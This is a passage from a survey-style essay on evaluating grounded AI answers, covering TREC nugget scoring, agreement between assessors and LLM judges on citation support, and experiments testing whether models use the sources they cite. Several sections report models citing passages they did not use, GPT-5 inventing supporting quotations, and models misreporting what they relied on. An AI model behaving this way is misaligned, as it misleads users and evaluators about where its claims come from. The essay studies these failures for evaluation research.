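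To address this, they weighted each nugget by the number of assessors who called it vital. Rankings from the weighted scores agreed with the individual assessors' rankings at a mean tau of 0.93 to 0.94. Part of that improvement is automatic, because each assessor's own votes count toward the weights. Adding a second assessor helped significantly. Further assessors improved tau little but did reduce the number of questions with a median score of zero.

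TREC tried the weights in 2006. Dang and Lin found that one assessor's scores correlated with the weighted scores at 0.987 when averaged over all 75 questions, but at only 0.870 on single questions, so averaging hid much of the disagreement, as it did with documents.

### From relevant documents to an answer's score

TREC revived nuggets for grounded answers in 2024. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, describe how language models can carry out each step, and Upadhyay and colleagues describe the 2025 version:

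1. Assessors or language models grade the pooled documents for relevance. Every document above the lowest grade goes on to the next step.
2. A language model extracts nuggets from these documents. In 2024, GPT-4o worked through the documents and kept updating a list of at most 30 facts, each up to 12 words long. In 2025, four models proposed lists and GPT-4.1 merged them.
3. The model labels each nugget vital or okay. In some versions, NIST's assessors then post-edit the list by rewriting nuggets, splitting them or changing their labels.
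4. An assessor or a model compares each answer with the list and decides whether it contains each nugget fully, partly or not at all. The wording may differ. TREC calls these grades "support" too, although they have nothing to do with citations.
5. The evaluator divides the number of vital nuggets the answer fully contains by the number of vital nuggets on the list. This is strict vital recall. Okay nuggets and partial matches earn nothing.

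The nugget list is reusable, but somebody or something has to match it to every new answer.

Much of the disagreement about relevance has no effect on the first step, which is collecting facts, or nuggets, from the accepted documents. If one assessor grades a document 2 and another grades it 4, it contributes its facts either way. Only a disagreement about the lowest grade can remove a document, and even then its facts remain if another accepted document contains them. Pradeep and colleagues compared the nuggets GPT-4o extracted using NIST's relevance labels with those it extracted using labels from the LLM judge UMBRELA. For the question about African rulers, they found the two lists quite similar. Samples from both include the sale of captives to Europeans and the exchange of captives for firearms.

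But the effect can be large when a disputed document is the only source of a fact. Suppose Anna and Ben evaluate two answers, X and Y, to the query "do goldfish grow". Anna accepts three documents. Ben rejects document 3 and rates one of Anna's vital nuggets as only okay.

| Nugget | Source | Anna | Ben | In X? | In Y? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish keep growing for years | documents 1 and 2 | vital | vital | yes | yes |
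| Dirty water stunts them | document 1 | vital | vital | yes | no |
| They can grow longer than 30 cm | document 2 | vital | okay | no | yes |
| Stunted fish die younger | document 3 | vital | not listed | no | yes |
| Pond fish outgrow tank fish | document 2 | okay | okay | yes | no |

With Anna's list, X contains two of the four vital nuggets and scores 0.50, while Y contains three and scores 0.75. When Ben rejects document 3, the list loses the nugget about stunted fish, and both answers score 2/3. When he also reclassifies the nugget about length, X contains both remaining vital nuggets and scores 1, while Y contains one and scores 0.50. The ranking of the two answers has reversed, even though Anna and Ben agree on two of the three documents and would match the nuggets to the answers identically. If document 1 had also mentioned that stunted fish die younger, rejecting document 3 would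 not have changed the scores.

### Which stage changes the ranking most?

In 2025, Upadhyay and colleagues compared four versions of the procedure, each giving people one more job than the last. The comparison covers 20 runs and 22 topics. The published strict vital scores, which have two decimals, give these correlations with the version in which people do the most:

| Version | Relevance labels | Nuggets | Matching | Tau with the last version |
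|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic | models | models | model | about 0.81 |
| Human relevance labels | NIST | models | model | 0.78 |
| Post-edited nuggets | NIST | models, then NIST | model | 0.84 |
| Human matching | NIST | models, then NIST | NIST | – |

Upadhyay and colleagues also plotted the scores for individual topics. The vital scores scattered less around those from human matching when NIST supplied the relevance labels, and least when its assessors had also edited the nuggets. They conclude that human relevance judgments stabilize the evaluation. That may be true of single topics, but human relevance labels alone did not bring the ranking of runs closer to the one from human matching. The difference between 0.81 and 0.78 comes from only three or four of 190 pairs of runs, too few to show that the labels made the ranking worse.

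Comparing each version with the next isolates one stage at a time. Replacing the models' relevance labels with NIST's gives a tau of about 0.81 between the two rankings. Editing the nuggets gives 0.85, and having people instead of a model do the matching gives 0.84. With so few runs, these values are too close to single out one stage as the main source of disagreement. The fully automatic ranking is about as close to the one from human matching as the partly automatic rankings are, so some reversals at one stage evidently undo those at another.

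On a second measure, TREC counts each part of a topic, such as athlete compensation, as covered if the answer fully contains at least one of that part's nuggets. Losing one nugget often makes no difference, because another can take its place. Upadhyay and colleagues found that agreement depended less on who judged relevance on this measure than on the first. The ranking of runs agreed less with the ranking from human matching when people had post-edited the nuggets than when the nuggets were unedited.

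GPT-4.1 also matched nuggets more generously than NIST's assessors did. With the same post-edited nuggets, all 20 runs scored higher under its matching, averaging 0.34 instead of 0.25. A year earlier, Pradeep and colleagues had found that the matching model was stricter than the assessors. Raising the automatic scores in 2025 to correct for the strictness of 2024 would therefore have made them less accurate.

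Even the version with human matching uses nuggets written by models, which might bias the assessors toward answers the models would rate highly. One sign of this would be closer agreement between people and the model in matching, but Pradeep and colleagues checked the 2024 data and found no noticeable increase.

### Nuggets written by people

In RAGTIME, another TREC task, assessors wrote the nuggets without language models. According to *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026), they marked useful passages in news articles in four languages, then wrote questions that a good report should answer. They wrote an average of 16 questions per request, whereas in a trial run language models had turned the marked passages into 146 per request. People and models may therefore disagree about how finely to divide the content as well as about what is important.

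RAGTIME's organisers then scored the reports twice using the human nuggets, once mostly by hand and once with Llama 3 70B. The two rankings by nugget coverage had a tau of only 0.549, so nearly a quarter of the pairs of runs changed order. The scores also differed greatly. The run with the highest automatic coverage, 0.50, got 0.18 from the assessors.

This result reflects more than disagreement about nuggets. RAGTIME gives credit for a nugget only if the citations support the sentence that contains it, so an assessor who is strict about citations also lowers the coverage score. In addition, an error in distributing the work meant that assessors never received 7,961 of the 25,032 pairs of sentences and cited documents, which GPT-5 Mini labelled instead. If all the missing pairs are treated as supported, the resulting coverage ranking has a tau of 0.82 with the published one. The missing judgments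 could therefore account for some of the low agreement, and a stronger model than Llama might have done better.

Early scores from TREC 2026 show how much the nugget list can matter. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026), a report by a participating team, includes scores for the same 25 topics with two sets of nuggets. The median strict vital score was 0.488 with human-written nuggets and 0.155 with model-generated ones. The highest scores were much closer, at 0.729 and 0.666. The human-written lists also had a version of the F16 problem, since two topics had no vital nuggets. Every system scored zero on those topics, so the highest possible average was 0.92.

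A gap like that is hard to interpret without knowing how much two people's lists would differ. Dang and Lin considered having several assessors write lists from scratch, but found it too expensive. Somebody would also have had to align the lists, which is difficult when one assessor writes a single nugget where another writes three. Of the TREC tests described here, only the early pilot compared systems using separate lists by two people, and it had eight systems.

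## Do assessors agree on whether a citation supports a claim?

In the TREC 2024 evaluation of grounded answers, NIST's assessors and GPT-4o gave the same grade of support to only 56 percent of citations, but the systems ranked in much the same order under both sets of labels. How often two people agree is less clear, because evaluators rarely pay two people to label the same citations. Agreement also depends on what evaluators ask them to decide, which has varied between evaluations.

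### What counts as support?

Rashkin and colleagues say that a source P supports a sentence s if "a generic hearer" would affirm the statement "According to P, s". Assessors first decide whether they can understand the sentence in its context, and they judge support only if they can.

Assessors need context to judge sentences such as "he was 25 years old". In an answer to a question about George Harrison's first solo album, this means that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out, and the assessor has to judge that full claim. A source that gives Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date supports it, even though the reader has to work out the age.

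In another, harder example, the source gives the running times of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, *The Two Towers* and *The Return of the King* as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the sentence being assessed gives the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy's running time as 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the assessor has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times are for the cinema versions, which the source states only for the first. Rashkin and colleagues point out that such background knowledge may vary from person to person. Two assessors can therefore disagree about this sentence without either misreading anything.

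Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) used the same test in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, a well-known audit of four commercial search engines that write cited answers. In early 2023 they sent each engine 1,450 queries, and 34 trained crowd workers checked the citations. On average, citations fully supported 51.5 percent of sentences, and 74.5 percent of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The researchers expected a source for every statement about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic".

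Liu and colleagues judged whole sentences, but an evaluator could have assessors judge each claim separately. "Cups can be made of glass or plastic", for example, contains two claims. Splitting such sentences would replace many "partial" labels with one "full" and one "none". But Liu and colleagues saw no clear definition of a claim, so assessors would also have to agree on where to split a sentence, as they do with nuggets.

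A sentence with several citations also requires a rule for partial support. For example, a sentence might state that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cite a separate page for each benefit. Each page supports only half of the sentence, but Liu and colleagues count the sentence as fully supported and both citations as correct. Under their rule, a partly supporting citation is correct only if the citations together support the whole sentence and none does so alone.

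The middle grade is the least well defined. In the 2023 audit, "partial" meant that the source supported some of the sentence while the rest was missing from the source or contradicted by it. A sentence with one unsupported adjective would get the same label as a sentence that is half wrong. TREC's definition of "no support" is also awkward, because it requires a passage to be completely irrelevant and to support no part of the sentence. Neither "none" nor "partial" quite fits a passage that is on the right subject but supports nothing in the sentence. The prompt that GPT-4o received in 2024 mentioned only the second condition, so it was slightly clearer on this point than TREC's published definition.

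### From labels to scores

TREC turns the labels into two scores. Full support counts as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0.

weighted precision = sum of these values / number of citations judged

weighted recall = sum of these values / number of sentences in the answer

Thakur and colleagues give the example of a three-sentence answer. The first sentence cites a passage that partly supports it, the second cites one that fully supports it, and the third has no citation. Weighted precision is (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75 and weighted recall is (0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.5. Leaving out a citation therefore lowers recall but not precision.

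Systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, too many for TREC to have people read them all, so its assessors and GPT-4o judged only the first citation of each sentence. This makes the two scores identical if every sentence has at least one citation. The cycling sentence, which earns full marks in the 2023 audit, gets only 0.5 at TREC because the second page doesn't count. Weighted precision is meant partly to discourage unnecessary citations, but under this rule a system that puts a good citation first can add 19 useless ones without lowering its score.

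### People and GPT-4o at TREC 2024

The main evidence on agreement comes from *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), which compared NIST's assessors with GPT-4o on answers from 45 runs to 36 topics. On 22 topics, the assessors worked from scratch, labelling 6,742 pairs of a sentence and a cited passage. On the other 14, they edited GPT-4o's labels for 4,165 pairs.

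For the topics that people judged from scratch, the labels were distributed as follows, in percent of all pairs:

| | GPT-4o: none | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor: none | 13.7 | 15.1 | 5.9 | 34.7 |
| Assessor: partial | 2.8 | 11.9 | 9.8 | 24.5 |
| Assessor: full | 1.5 | 8.9 | 30.4 | 40.8 |
| Total | 18.0 | 35.9 | 46.1 | 100 |

The diagonal adds up to 56 percent, the share on which they agreed. Chance agreement is 0.347 × 0.180 + 0.245 × 0.359 + 0.408 × 0.461 = 0.34, so Cohen's kappa is (0.56 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) = 0.33. Giving half credit for neighbouring grades raises kappa to 0.43.

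When GPT-4o and the assessor disagreed, GPT-4o usually gave the higher grade. It did so in 30.8 percent of pairs, while the assessor graded higher in 13.2 percent. The assessors found no support for 34.7 percent of citations, and GPT-4o found none for 18.0 percent. Average support, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.53 with the assessors' labels and 0.64 with GPT-4o's. The top row of the table is more worrying for anyone trying to find bad citations, because GPT-4o rejected only 39 percent of those the assessors considered unsupported.

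Despite this, the two sets of labels ranked the runs similarly. Tau was 0.884 for weighted precision and 0.892 for weighted recall. On single topics it averaged only 0.60 and 0.64, so much of the agreement came from averaging over topics, as it does for relevance. The ranking changed little because practically every run scored higher under GPT-4o's labels, but some gained more than others. The increase in weighted precision ranged from less than 0.01 to almost 0.19, and one run dropped from 13th place to 20th because its score rose less than those of its neighbours.

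The ranking also held up fairly well among the best runs. The published scores give a tau of 0.82 for the ten runs with the highest weighted precision under the assessors' labels, and 0.74 for the top 20. In the relevance comparison from the same year, tau for the top 20 was 0.51. The two comparisons used different runs and measures, so the higher tau doesn't prove that support is easier to judge. The top 20 runs in the support comparison also differed a lot in how well they cited, with scores from 0.55 to 0.79, which makes them easier to rank.

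One run in the published tables ranks 19th with GPT-4o's labels and last with the NIST assessors', apparently because people labelled only a small part of it. The tables list about 14 sentences per answer for this run under GPT-4o and fewer than two under NIST. The other 44 runs alone give a tau of 0.884, which suggests that the published figure leaves this run out.

When the assessors could see GPT-4o's labels, exact agreement rose to 72 percent and kappa to 0.57. Disagreements in which the assessor chose "none" and GPT-4o chose "partial" fell from 15.1 to 8.5 percent, while those between "none" and "full" stayed at about 6 percent. This pattern would be expected if assessors accepted debatable labels but overruled plainly wrong ones. However, the two conditions covered different topics, so seeing the labels may not explain the whole increase. GPT-4o's labels were distributed similarly in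 both sets of topics, which makes a large difference in difficulty less likely but does not rule it out. Higher agreement also does not mean the labels were better, because seeing a label can influence the assessor.

The rankings of runs agreed less in this condition, even though agreement on labels was higher. Tau was 0.79 for weighted precision and 0.82 for weighted recall. The smaller number of topics may be the reason, because averaging over 14 topics removes less noise than averaging over 22.

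### Who was right?

To find out whether GPT-4o or the first assessors had made the mistakes, Thakur and colleagues randomly drew 15 of their disagreements per topic, 537 in total, and had another person label them from scratch. On the topics that the first assessors had also judged from scratch, this person chose GPT-4o's label in 51 percent of cases, the first assessor's in 31 percent and the remaining grade in 18 percent. On the post-edited topics, this person chose GPT-4o's label in 52 percent of cases and the first assessor's in 37 percent.

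The sample included both mild and drastic disagreements, so by this one person's standards GPT-4o did better than the first assessors. As with relevance, re-judging only disagreements can't show how often GPT-4o and the first assessors were both wrong. The study did not directly measure how often two people would agree, but its results give a rough upper limit. If the third assessor had confirmed every label on which GPT-4o and the first assessors agreed, the third assessor would have matched the first assessors on 56 + 0.31 × 44 = 70 percent of all pairs and GPT-4o on 78 percent, and the true figures are probably lower.

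In the sample, the first assessors chose "none" for 47 percent of the pairs, GPT-4o chose "partial" for about half, and the third assessor chose "full" for half. Llama 3.1 405B, which received the same prompt as GPT-4o, also chose "partial" for about half. On the topics judged from scratch, Llama's kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the first assessors. The sample exaggerates this contrast because it excludes the pairs on which GPT-4o and the first assessors agreed, but both models evidently tended to choose the middle grade.

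Human assessors' mistakes came mostly from careless reading. In an answer about how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships, one sentence stated that Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The cited passage gives both ages, yet the assessor marked the sentence as unsupported. Assessors were especially likely to miss information in the middle or at the end of a passage. They also found support where there was none. One marked a sentence about Swift dating Harry Styles as fully supported, though the cited text never mentions Styles. Thakur and colleagues suspect that assessors sometimes relied on what they already knew.

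GPT-4o sometimes failed to check the whole sentence, particularly its end, and judged it fully supported too early. It treated similar terms, such as "police" and "security specialists", as equivalent. It also rated passages as partial support when they shared only the sentence's theme, a case that TREC's definitions handle badly.

Some of the mistakes attributed to GPT-4o are debatable. One sentence claimed that "some partners" had reportedly taken advantage of Swift's naivety, but the cited passage reports this only about John Mayer. GPT-4o graded this as partial support, while the assessor graded it as full support. Thakur and colleagues side with the assessor, but a strict reader could object that one partner is not several. Whether GPT-4o was wrong depends on how much a sentence may generalise from its source, which the three grades don't define.

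### TREC 2025

A year later, TREC repeated the comparison with a newer open-weight model, GPT-OSS 120B, on 17 topics with longer requests. All of NIST's assessors worked without seeing the model's labels. Upadhyay and colleagues report a strong correlation between run scores from the assessors' labels and those from the model's, and call the model "a reliable surrogate for manual evaluation at the run level". Across the 55 runs with both scores published, tau for weighted recall is about 0.84.

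The model's labels were again more lenient. All 55 runs scored higher with them, and average weighted recall was 0.55 instead of 0.42. The gap was at least as large as in 2024, when average support was 0.11 higher under GPT-4o than under the assessors, although the two figures are not strictly comparable. One run rose from 0.48 to 0.79 and from 17th place to sixth, a change in rank that subtracting a constant from the model's scores could not have corrected.

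The result was the same with a different model, different topics and new human labels. Language models can rank systems by citation quality about as people do, but they rate the citations substantially higher. TREC did not have a second person label the same answers in either year, so it remains possible that NIST's assessors were too strict. The third assessor's preference for "full" in 2024 suggests that some of them were.

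### Does a good judge stay good on other data?

*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) tests whether an automatic scorer that agrees with people on one set of answers also agrees with them on another. The study uses eight scorers and four datasets, with a total of 1,610 human labels for whether the cited evidence supports a sentence of a generated answer.

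Each scorer gives every sentence a number, and Ding and colleagues measured how well that number separates supported from unsupported sentences. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen supported sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unsupported one. A perfect scorer reaches 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The table shows three of the eight scorers. The entailment model predicts whether one text follows from another, BERTScore uses a language model to measure how similar two texts are, and MiniCheck is a model built to check claims against documents.

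| Scorer | AttributedQA | LFQA | Stanford-GenSearch | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| MiniCheck | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Best of all eight | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

The entailment model was the best of the eight scorers on the short claims of AttributedQA and close to useless on the long answers of LFQA. Between these two datasets, 23 of the 28 pairs of scorers changed order, giving a Kendall's tau of −0.64. Ding and colleagues also simulated an evaluator who picks the scorer with the best average on three datasets and applies it to the fourth. On average, the chosen scorer was 0.172 below the best scorer for the fourth dataset.

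The same entailment model was again the best scorer on HAGRID, at 0.80, even though HAGRID's answers are also long, so answer length doesn't fully explain the failure. The length of the evidence may matter more, since HAGRID's evidence consists of short quotes while LFQA's passages run to about 320 words. But when Ding and colleagues compared examples with evidence of similar length, the model still did much better on AttributedQA than on ExpertQA.

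LLM judges were steadier. Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.73 and 0.92 on the four datasets, though 15 percent of its outputs contained no usable score. In a separate test, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 each labelled 160 items. They agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.83 but with the human labels at only about 0.47. Measured against the human labels, Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 93 percent on AttributedQA to 58 percent on ExpertQA, and GPT-5.4's fell from 88 to 63 percent.

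Ding and colleagues correctly conclude that two models agreeing is not evidence that they are right, but the figures don't show that the models are wrong either. Every method did badly on ExpertQA, including three additional ones. One possible reason is that the human labels are inconsistent, in which case no judge could predict them well. A second set of human labels for the same 160 items would show whether two people score above 0.47.

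The study covers single sentences, not the ranking of systems, and a poor scorer may still rank systems well enough. But a scorer that fails on long evidence will probably penalize systems that cite long passages.

### Legal citations

Lawyers have long checked whether citations support claims, and they cite specific pages, so researchers can easily create wrong citations by altering real ones. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took real citations from US court opinions and legal briefs and replaced the cited case in some of them with an unrelated one. In others, Verma made a subtler change, keeping the case but changing the page number. Verma treated the original citations as correct and the altered ones as wrong.

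Three legal analysts checked a small sample. On average, their labels matched the constructed ones for 88 percent of the citations from court opinions and 84 percent of those from briefs. One analyst's labels matched for only 77 percent of the citations from opinions and 70 percent of those from briefs. All three labelled the same ten citations from each source and agreed on nine from the opinions and eight from the briefs.

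Ten items are too few to establish a rate of agreement. For the briefs, Fleiss' kappa was −0.07, although Gwet's AC1 was 0.85. Both values fit a sample in which 28 of the 30 labels were the same and the two exceptions fell on different citations. Such a sample also can't show whether the analysts would agree on which citations are bad. For the court opinions, kappa was 0.86, so the analysts used both labels and still disagreed on only one citation.

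The fourteen model configurations that Verma tested caught 93 to 100 percent of citations to the wrong case. When a citation gave the wrong page, they caught only 37 to 61 percent in court opinions and 52 to 83 percent in briefs. In one example, a passage quotes a court's statement that a claim "must be analyzed in context", but the altered citation leads to a page about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and invented a supporting quotation. For about two-thirds of the altered page citations it missed, GPT-5 wrote that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that isn't there.

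Verma attributes these failures to models accepting a page because it is on the right topic. GPT-4o made the same mistake at TREC when it rated citations as partial support because they shared a theme with the claim. More explicit instructions to check the page itself helped models catch wrong pages, but also made them reject more good citations. GPT-5's detection of wrong pages in court opinions rose from 55.5 to 68.8 percent, while the share of valid citations it flagged rose from 11.6 to 16.9 percent. Because the models became stricter overall, their ability to tell good citations from bad ones improved less than the detection rate suggests.

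Some of the apparent misses may be correct answers. A neighbouring page of the same opinion can also support the claim, and the analysts disagreed with 12 to 16 percent of the constructed labels. The analysts also received the whole cited document, while the models saw only the cited page, so the comparison doesn't show how well a person would do with only that page.

### Where agreement is high

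Reported agreement ranges from 56 percent at TREC 2024 to more than 82 percent in the 2023 audit, where Liu and colleagues had three people each judge 250 randomly chosen answers. Part of the gap comes from how the studies counted agreement.

Agreement rises when there are fewer grades. When "partial" and "none" are merged in the TREC table, the assessors and GPT-4o agree on 74 percent of citations, with a kappa of 0.47. Merging "partial" and "full" instead gives 75 percent and a kappa of 0.37. The higher kappa in the first case suggests that it is easier to tell whether a passage supports everything in a sentence than whether it supports any of it.

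| Comparison | Labels | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, pairs of crowd workers | several judgments | over 82% | – |
| Thakur and colleagues, assessor and GPT-4o | three grades | 56% | 0.33 |
| The same labels, "full" against the rest | two | 74% | 0.47 |
| The same labels, "none" against the rest | two | 75% | 0.37 |
| Ding and colleagues, human labels and each LLM | two | – | about 0.47 |
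| Verma, three analysts on ten court citations | two | 90% unanimous | 0.86 |

Correcting for chance narrows the gap as well. If assessors accept three in four citations, as the audit's average precision might suggest, two assessors would agree by chance 62.5 percent of the time. Raw agreement of 82 percent would then give a kappa of 0.52, not far above the values for people and models. The crowd workers had passed a qualification test and received individual feedback on their mistakes, so some of their agreement may come from training.

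Easy items probably account for some of the rest. The search engines in the audit often copied or closely paraphrased the pages they cited, and anyone who finds the copied passage can see that it supports the sentence. Bing Chat stayed closest to its sources and had the highest citation precision, 89.5 percent, but the crowd workers rated its answers the least helpful of the four. Similarly, in TREC 2025, the run with the best citations according to NIST's assessors covered the fewest vital nuggets of the 20 runs whose answers people had matched to nuggets. The short claims in AttributedQA, where the two language models came closest to the human labels, are also easy to judge.

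Artificial errors can also inflate agreement. Replacing a case with an unrelated one produces a citation that hardly anyone would defend. Real answers more often contain sentences that generalise from one example or combine several sources, and reasonable people disagree about whether their citations support them. The wrong page numbers are less obvious errors, but the analysts' agreement on them is based on only a handful of citations.

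No study here directly compares agreement on copied sentences with agreement on reworded ones. The audit's annotations would allow this comparison, because the crowd workers pasted in the sentences from each page that they considered evidence. If agreement drops sharply as answers depart from their sources' wording, high average agreement mostly reflects how much the system copied.

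## Can assessors tell whether an answer used the source it cites?

Assessors usually can't tell, because the text they read doesn't contain the evidence. If a long sentence is copied word for word from a web page, they can be fairly sure that the model used the page, but a short fact gives them no such evidence. As in the Joker example, the model may have answered from memory and then picked a source that supported the answer. Well-known facts are the hardest to judge. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document stating this. The model could probably have answered without the document, and almost any source on the subject would confirm the answer.

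*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) points out that whether a source corroborates a text doesn't depend on the model that wrote the text. A support label therefore can't show whether an answer used the source it cites.

A lack of support is more informative, because if the cited page doesn't contain a detail, the model probably got it elsewhere, although it may have misread the page. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) uses this inference to conclude that GPT-5.5's answers relied little on the documents they cited, after a toolkit that measures support gave them a "citation faithfulness" of only 0.417. The team's own system scored 0.758, but this doesn't show that it used its sources more, since an answer can match a source it didn't use.

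### What annotators can agree on

In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) had annotators sort the sentences of AI answers by source: the user's query, the retrieved passages, earlier sentences of the answer or the model's own knowledge. The annotators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.980, much higher than people usually reach when judging relevance or support.

This is because annotators were told to choose the model's own knowledge only if they could not find the information in the passages, the query or the rest of the answer, or reasonably infer it from them. A sentence that the model wrote from memory therefore counted as retrieved whenever a passage supported it. The annotators agreed on what the passages contained. They assigned 3.1 percent of sentences to the model's own knowledge, but this doesn't measure how often the models answered from memory.

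Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, make a more general argument about explanations of a model's output. They argue that people can judge how convincing an explanation is but not how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge that wouldn't need the explanation. For the same reason, people can't supply correct labels to test explanations against.

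If users do better with explanations, that doesn't show the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust it, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how it reached its answers. Citations could be useful in the same way without being faithful.

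Showing assessors a log of what the system did would help a little, because they could rule out citations to pages the system never retrieved. But according to *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), the logs of today's research agents record actions and references without linking each claim to the evidence behind it.

### Changing the passages and asking again

An experimenter can intervene in the process instead of judging its result. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, do this as follows:

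1. The model answers a question from retrieved passages, usually five, and cites them.
2. A program looks for a value, typically a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages. It skips the case if the question also contains the value.
3. The program replaces the value with a false one throughout the passages, including their titles.
4. The model answers the same question again from the edited passages.
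5. If the new answer gives the false value, the program labels it as coming from the passages. If it gives the original value, the label is "from memory". The program discards answers that give neither.

One model received passages dating the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, but it answered 1037 and cited two of those passages. When edited passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, the model answered June 29, 1967.

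Abbas and colleagues tested five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and one Llama model on 800 factual questions. They tested most of the models only with dates moved by 18 to 40 years. The table shows the percentage of labelled answers that came from memory.

| Model | Date moved 2–5 years | 18–40 years | 120–200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | – | 1.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | – | 6.5 | – |
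| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | – | 8.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 4.6 | 8.2 | 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 8.5 | 13.3 | 17.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | – | 15.7 | – |

The four larger models included a citation in 89 to 100 percent of the answers they gave from memory, about as often as in their other answers. A citation therefore doesn't indicate that the model used a passage.

The rates depend heavily on how far the new date is from the true one. It is reasonable for a model not to move the Seljuk Empire to the 19th century, and Abbas and colleagues accept that their test partly measures resistance to implausible evidence. The smallest date change comes closest to isolating the use of memory.

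The method also works only if the answer contains a value to change, such as a date or number. About 70 percent of the answers to the factual questions had one, but only 16.5 percent of the longer explanations in another dataset did. Nobody knows whether claims without dates or numbers behave the same way.

The increase with size within the Qwen family may not continue in the largest models. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini followed a document that contradicted their memory in 94 to 98 percent of cases in single-turn tests and 84 to 96 percent in multi-turn tests.

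Abbas and colleagues also report that automatic support checkers were no better than chance at telling answers from memory apart from other cited answers. They explain that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so the citation passes the check. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation, though it is a good one for ordinary answers, because the edit had removed the original value from every passage. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, none of the 35 answers from memory cited a passage containing the value they gave, while 96.5 percent of the other cited answers did. Searching the cited passage for the date would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The result shows that the checkers missed wrong dates. Testing the explanation would require running the checkers on the original answers and unedited passages.

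### What the experiment can establish

If a claim stays the same after the cited passage is edited, the model evidently didn't need the passage to make it. If the claim changes, the passage can determine what the model writes. Neither result fully settles whether the model used the passage in its original answer, when the passage and the model's memory agreed.

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce 220 of the tested values without any passages, yet it followed the edited passage in 191 of these cases. In the original run, either the passage or the model's memory could have been enough to produce the value. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) explains that experiments that change one thing and watch the result systematically miss causes that have a backup like this, and such backups are common in neural networks.

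Removing a passage is an even weaker test than changing it. If two passages name Heath Ledger and the experimenter deletes one, the model can still read the name in the other. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, remove each of ten documents in turn and acknowledge that an unchanged answer doesn't prove the removed document had no effect.

A changed answer can also mislead. In their worked example, about whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, the citations pass the audit but seven uncited documents count as influential. However, their method counts any rewording of the answer as influence and, unless a minimum applies, sets the threshold no higher than the median, so at least half of the documents will usually count as influential, whatever the model did.

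Citations can also change by chance. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) recorded searches by GPT-5.4 and had the model write the final answers again from the same material. When they repeated this with nothing changed, 15 percent of the model's decisions to cite or not cite a document came out differently. A citation that disappears after an edit might therefore have disappeared anyway. Abbas and colleagues avoid this by making the model always choose the most likely next word. Where that isn't possible, an experimenter has to regenerate the unedited version several times for comparison.

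Some experiments test the citation instead of the answer. Wallat and colleagues took short phrases from the answers of Command R+, a model built for citing sources, and appended them to passages that offered no evidence for them. The model then cited 12 percent of the altered passages that were random, 57 percent of those that were relevant but not previously cited, and 55 percent of those it had already cited for something else.

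Khan and Bhuyan added a control without the planted words. It showed that raw figures for passages already cited elsewhere can be meaningless, because all of those passages count as cited before any words are planted. For uncited passages, the control rate was almost zero, so the planted words accounted for the whole effect. The planted words moved 14.0 percent of a small Qwen model's citations on one set of Wikipedia questions and 2.9 percent on a set using web text. Three search agents trained from the same model were no more faithful. Their training rewarded correct answers, regardless of whether a citation named the passage the model used.

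A moved citation doesn't show that the answer came from memory, though. In the Joker example, the model may have read Ledger's name in the Ledger article and then cited the wrong source. Khan and Bhuyan also mention that the model may have been following their prompt, which tells it to answer only from the passages, since the altered passage does contain the planted words of the claim.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They ran the same question with a relevant and an irrelevant document, copied internal activations from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to start a citation. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", much depended on whether "Uganda" appeared in both the question and the document. The model's internal representation of the answer itself was not among the most decisive factors.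 This suggests that the model can decide to cite separately from working out the answer, at least for simple questions with one document.

Asking a model what it relied on is no substitute for testing it experimentally. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) uses counterfactual answers to check whether twelve models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, correctly report what they relied on. The leading models scored low, even though they almost always gave their report in the requested format.

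### Three people check the labels

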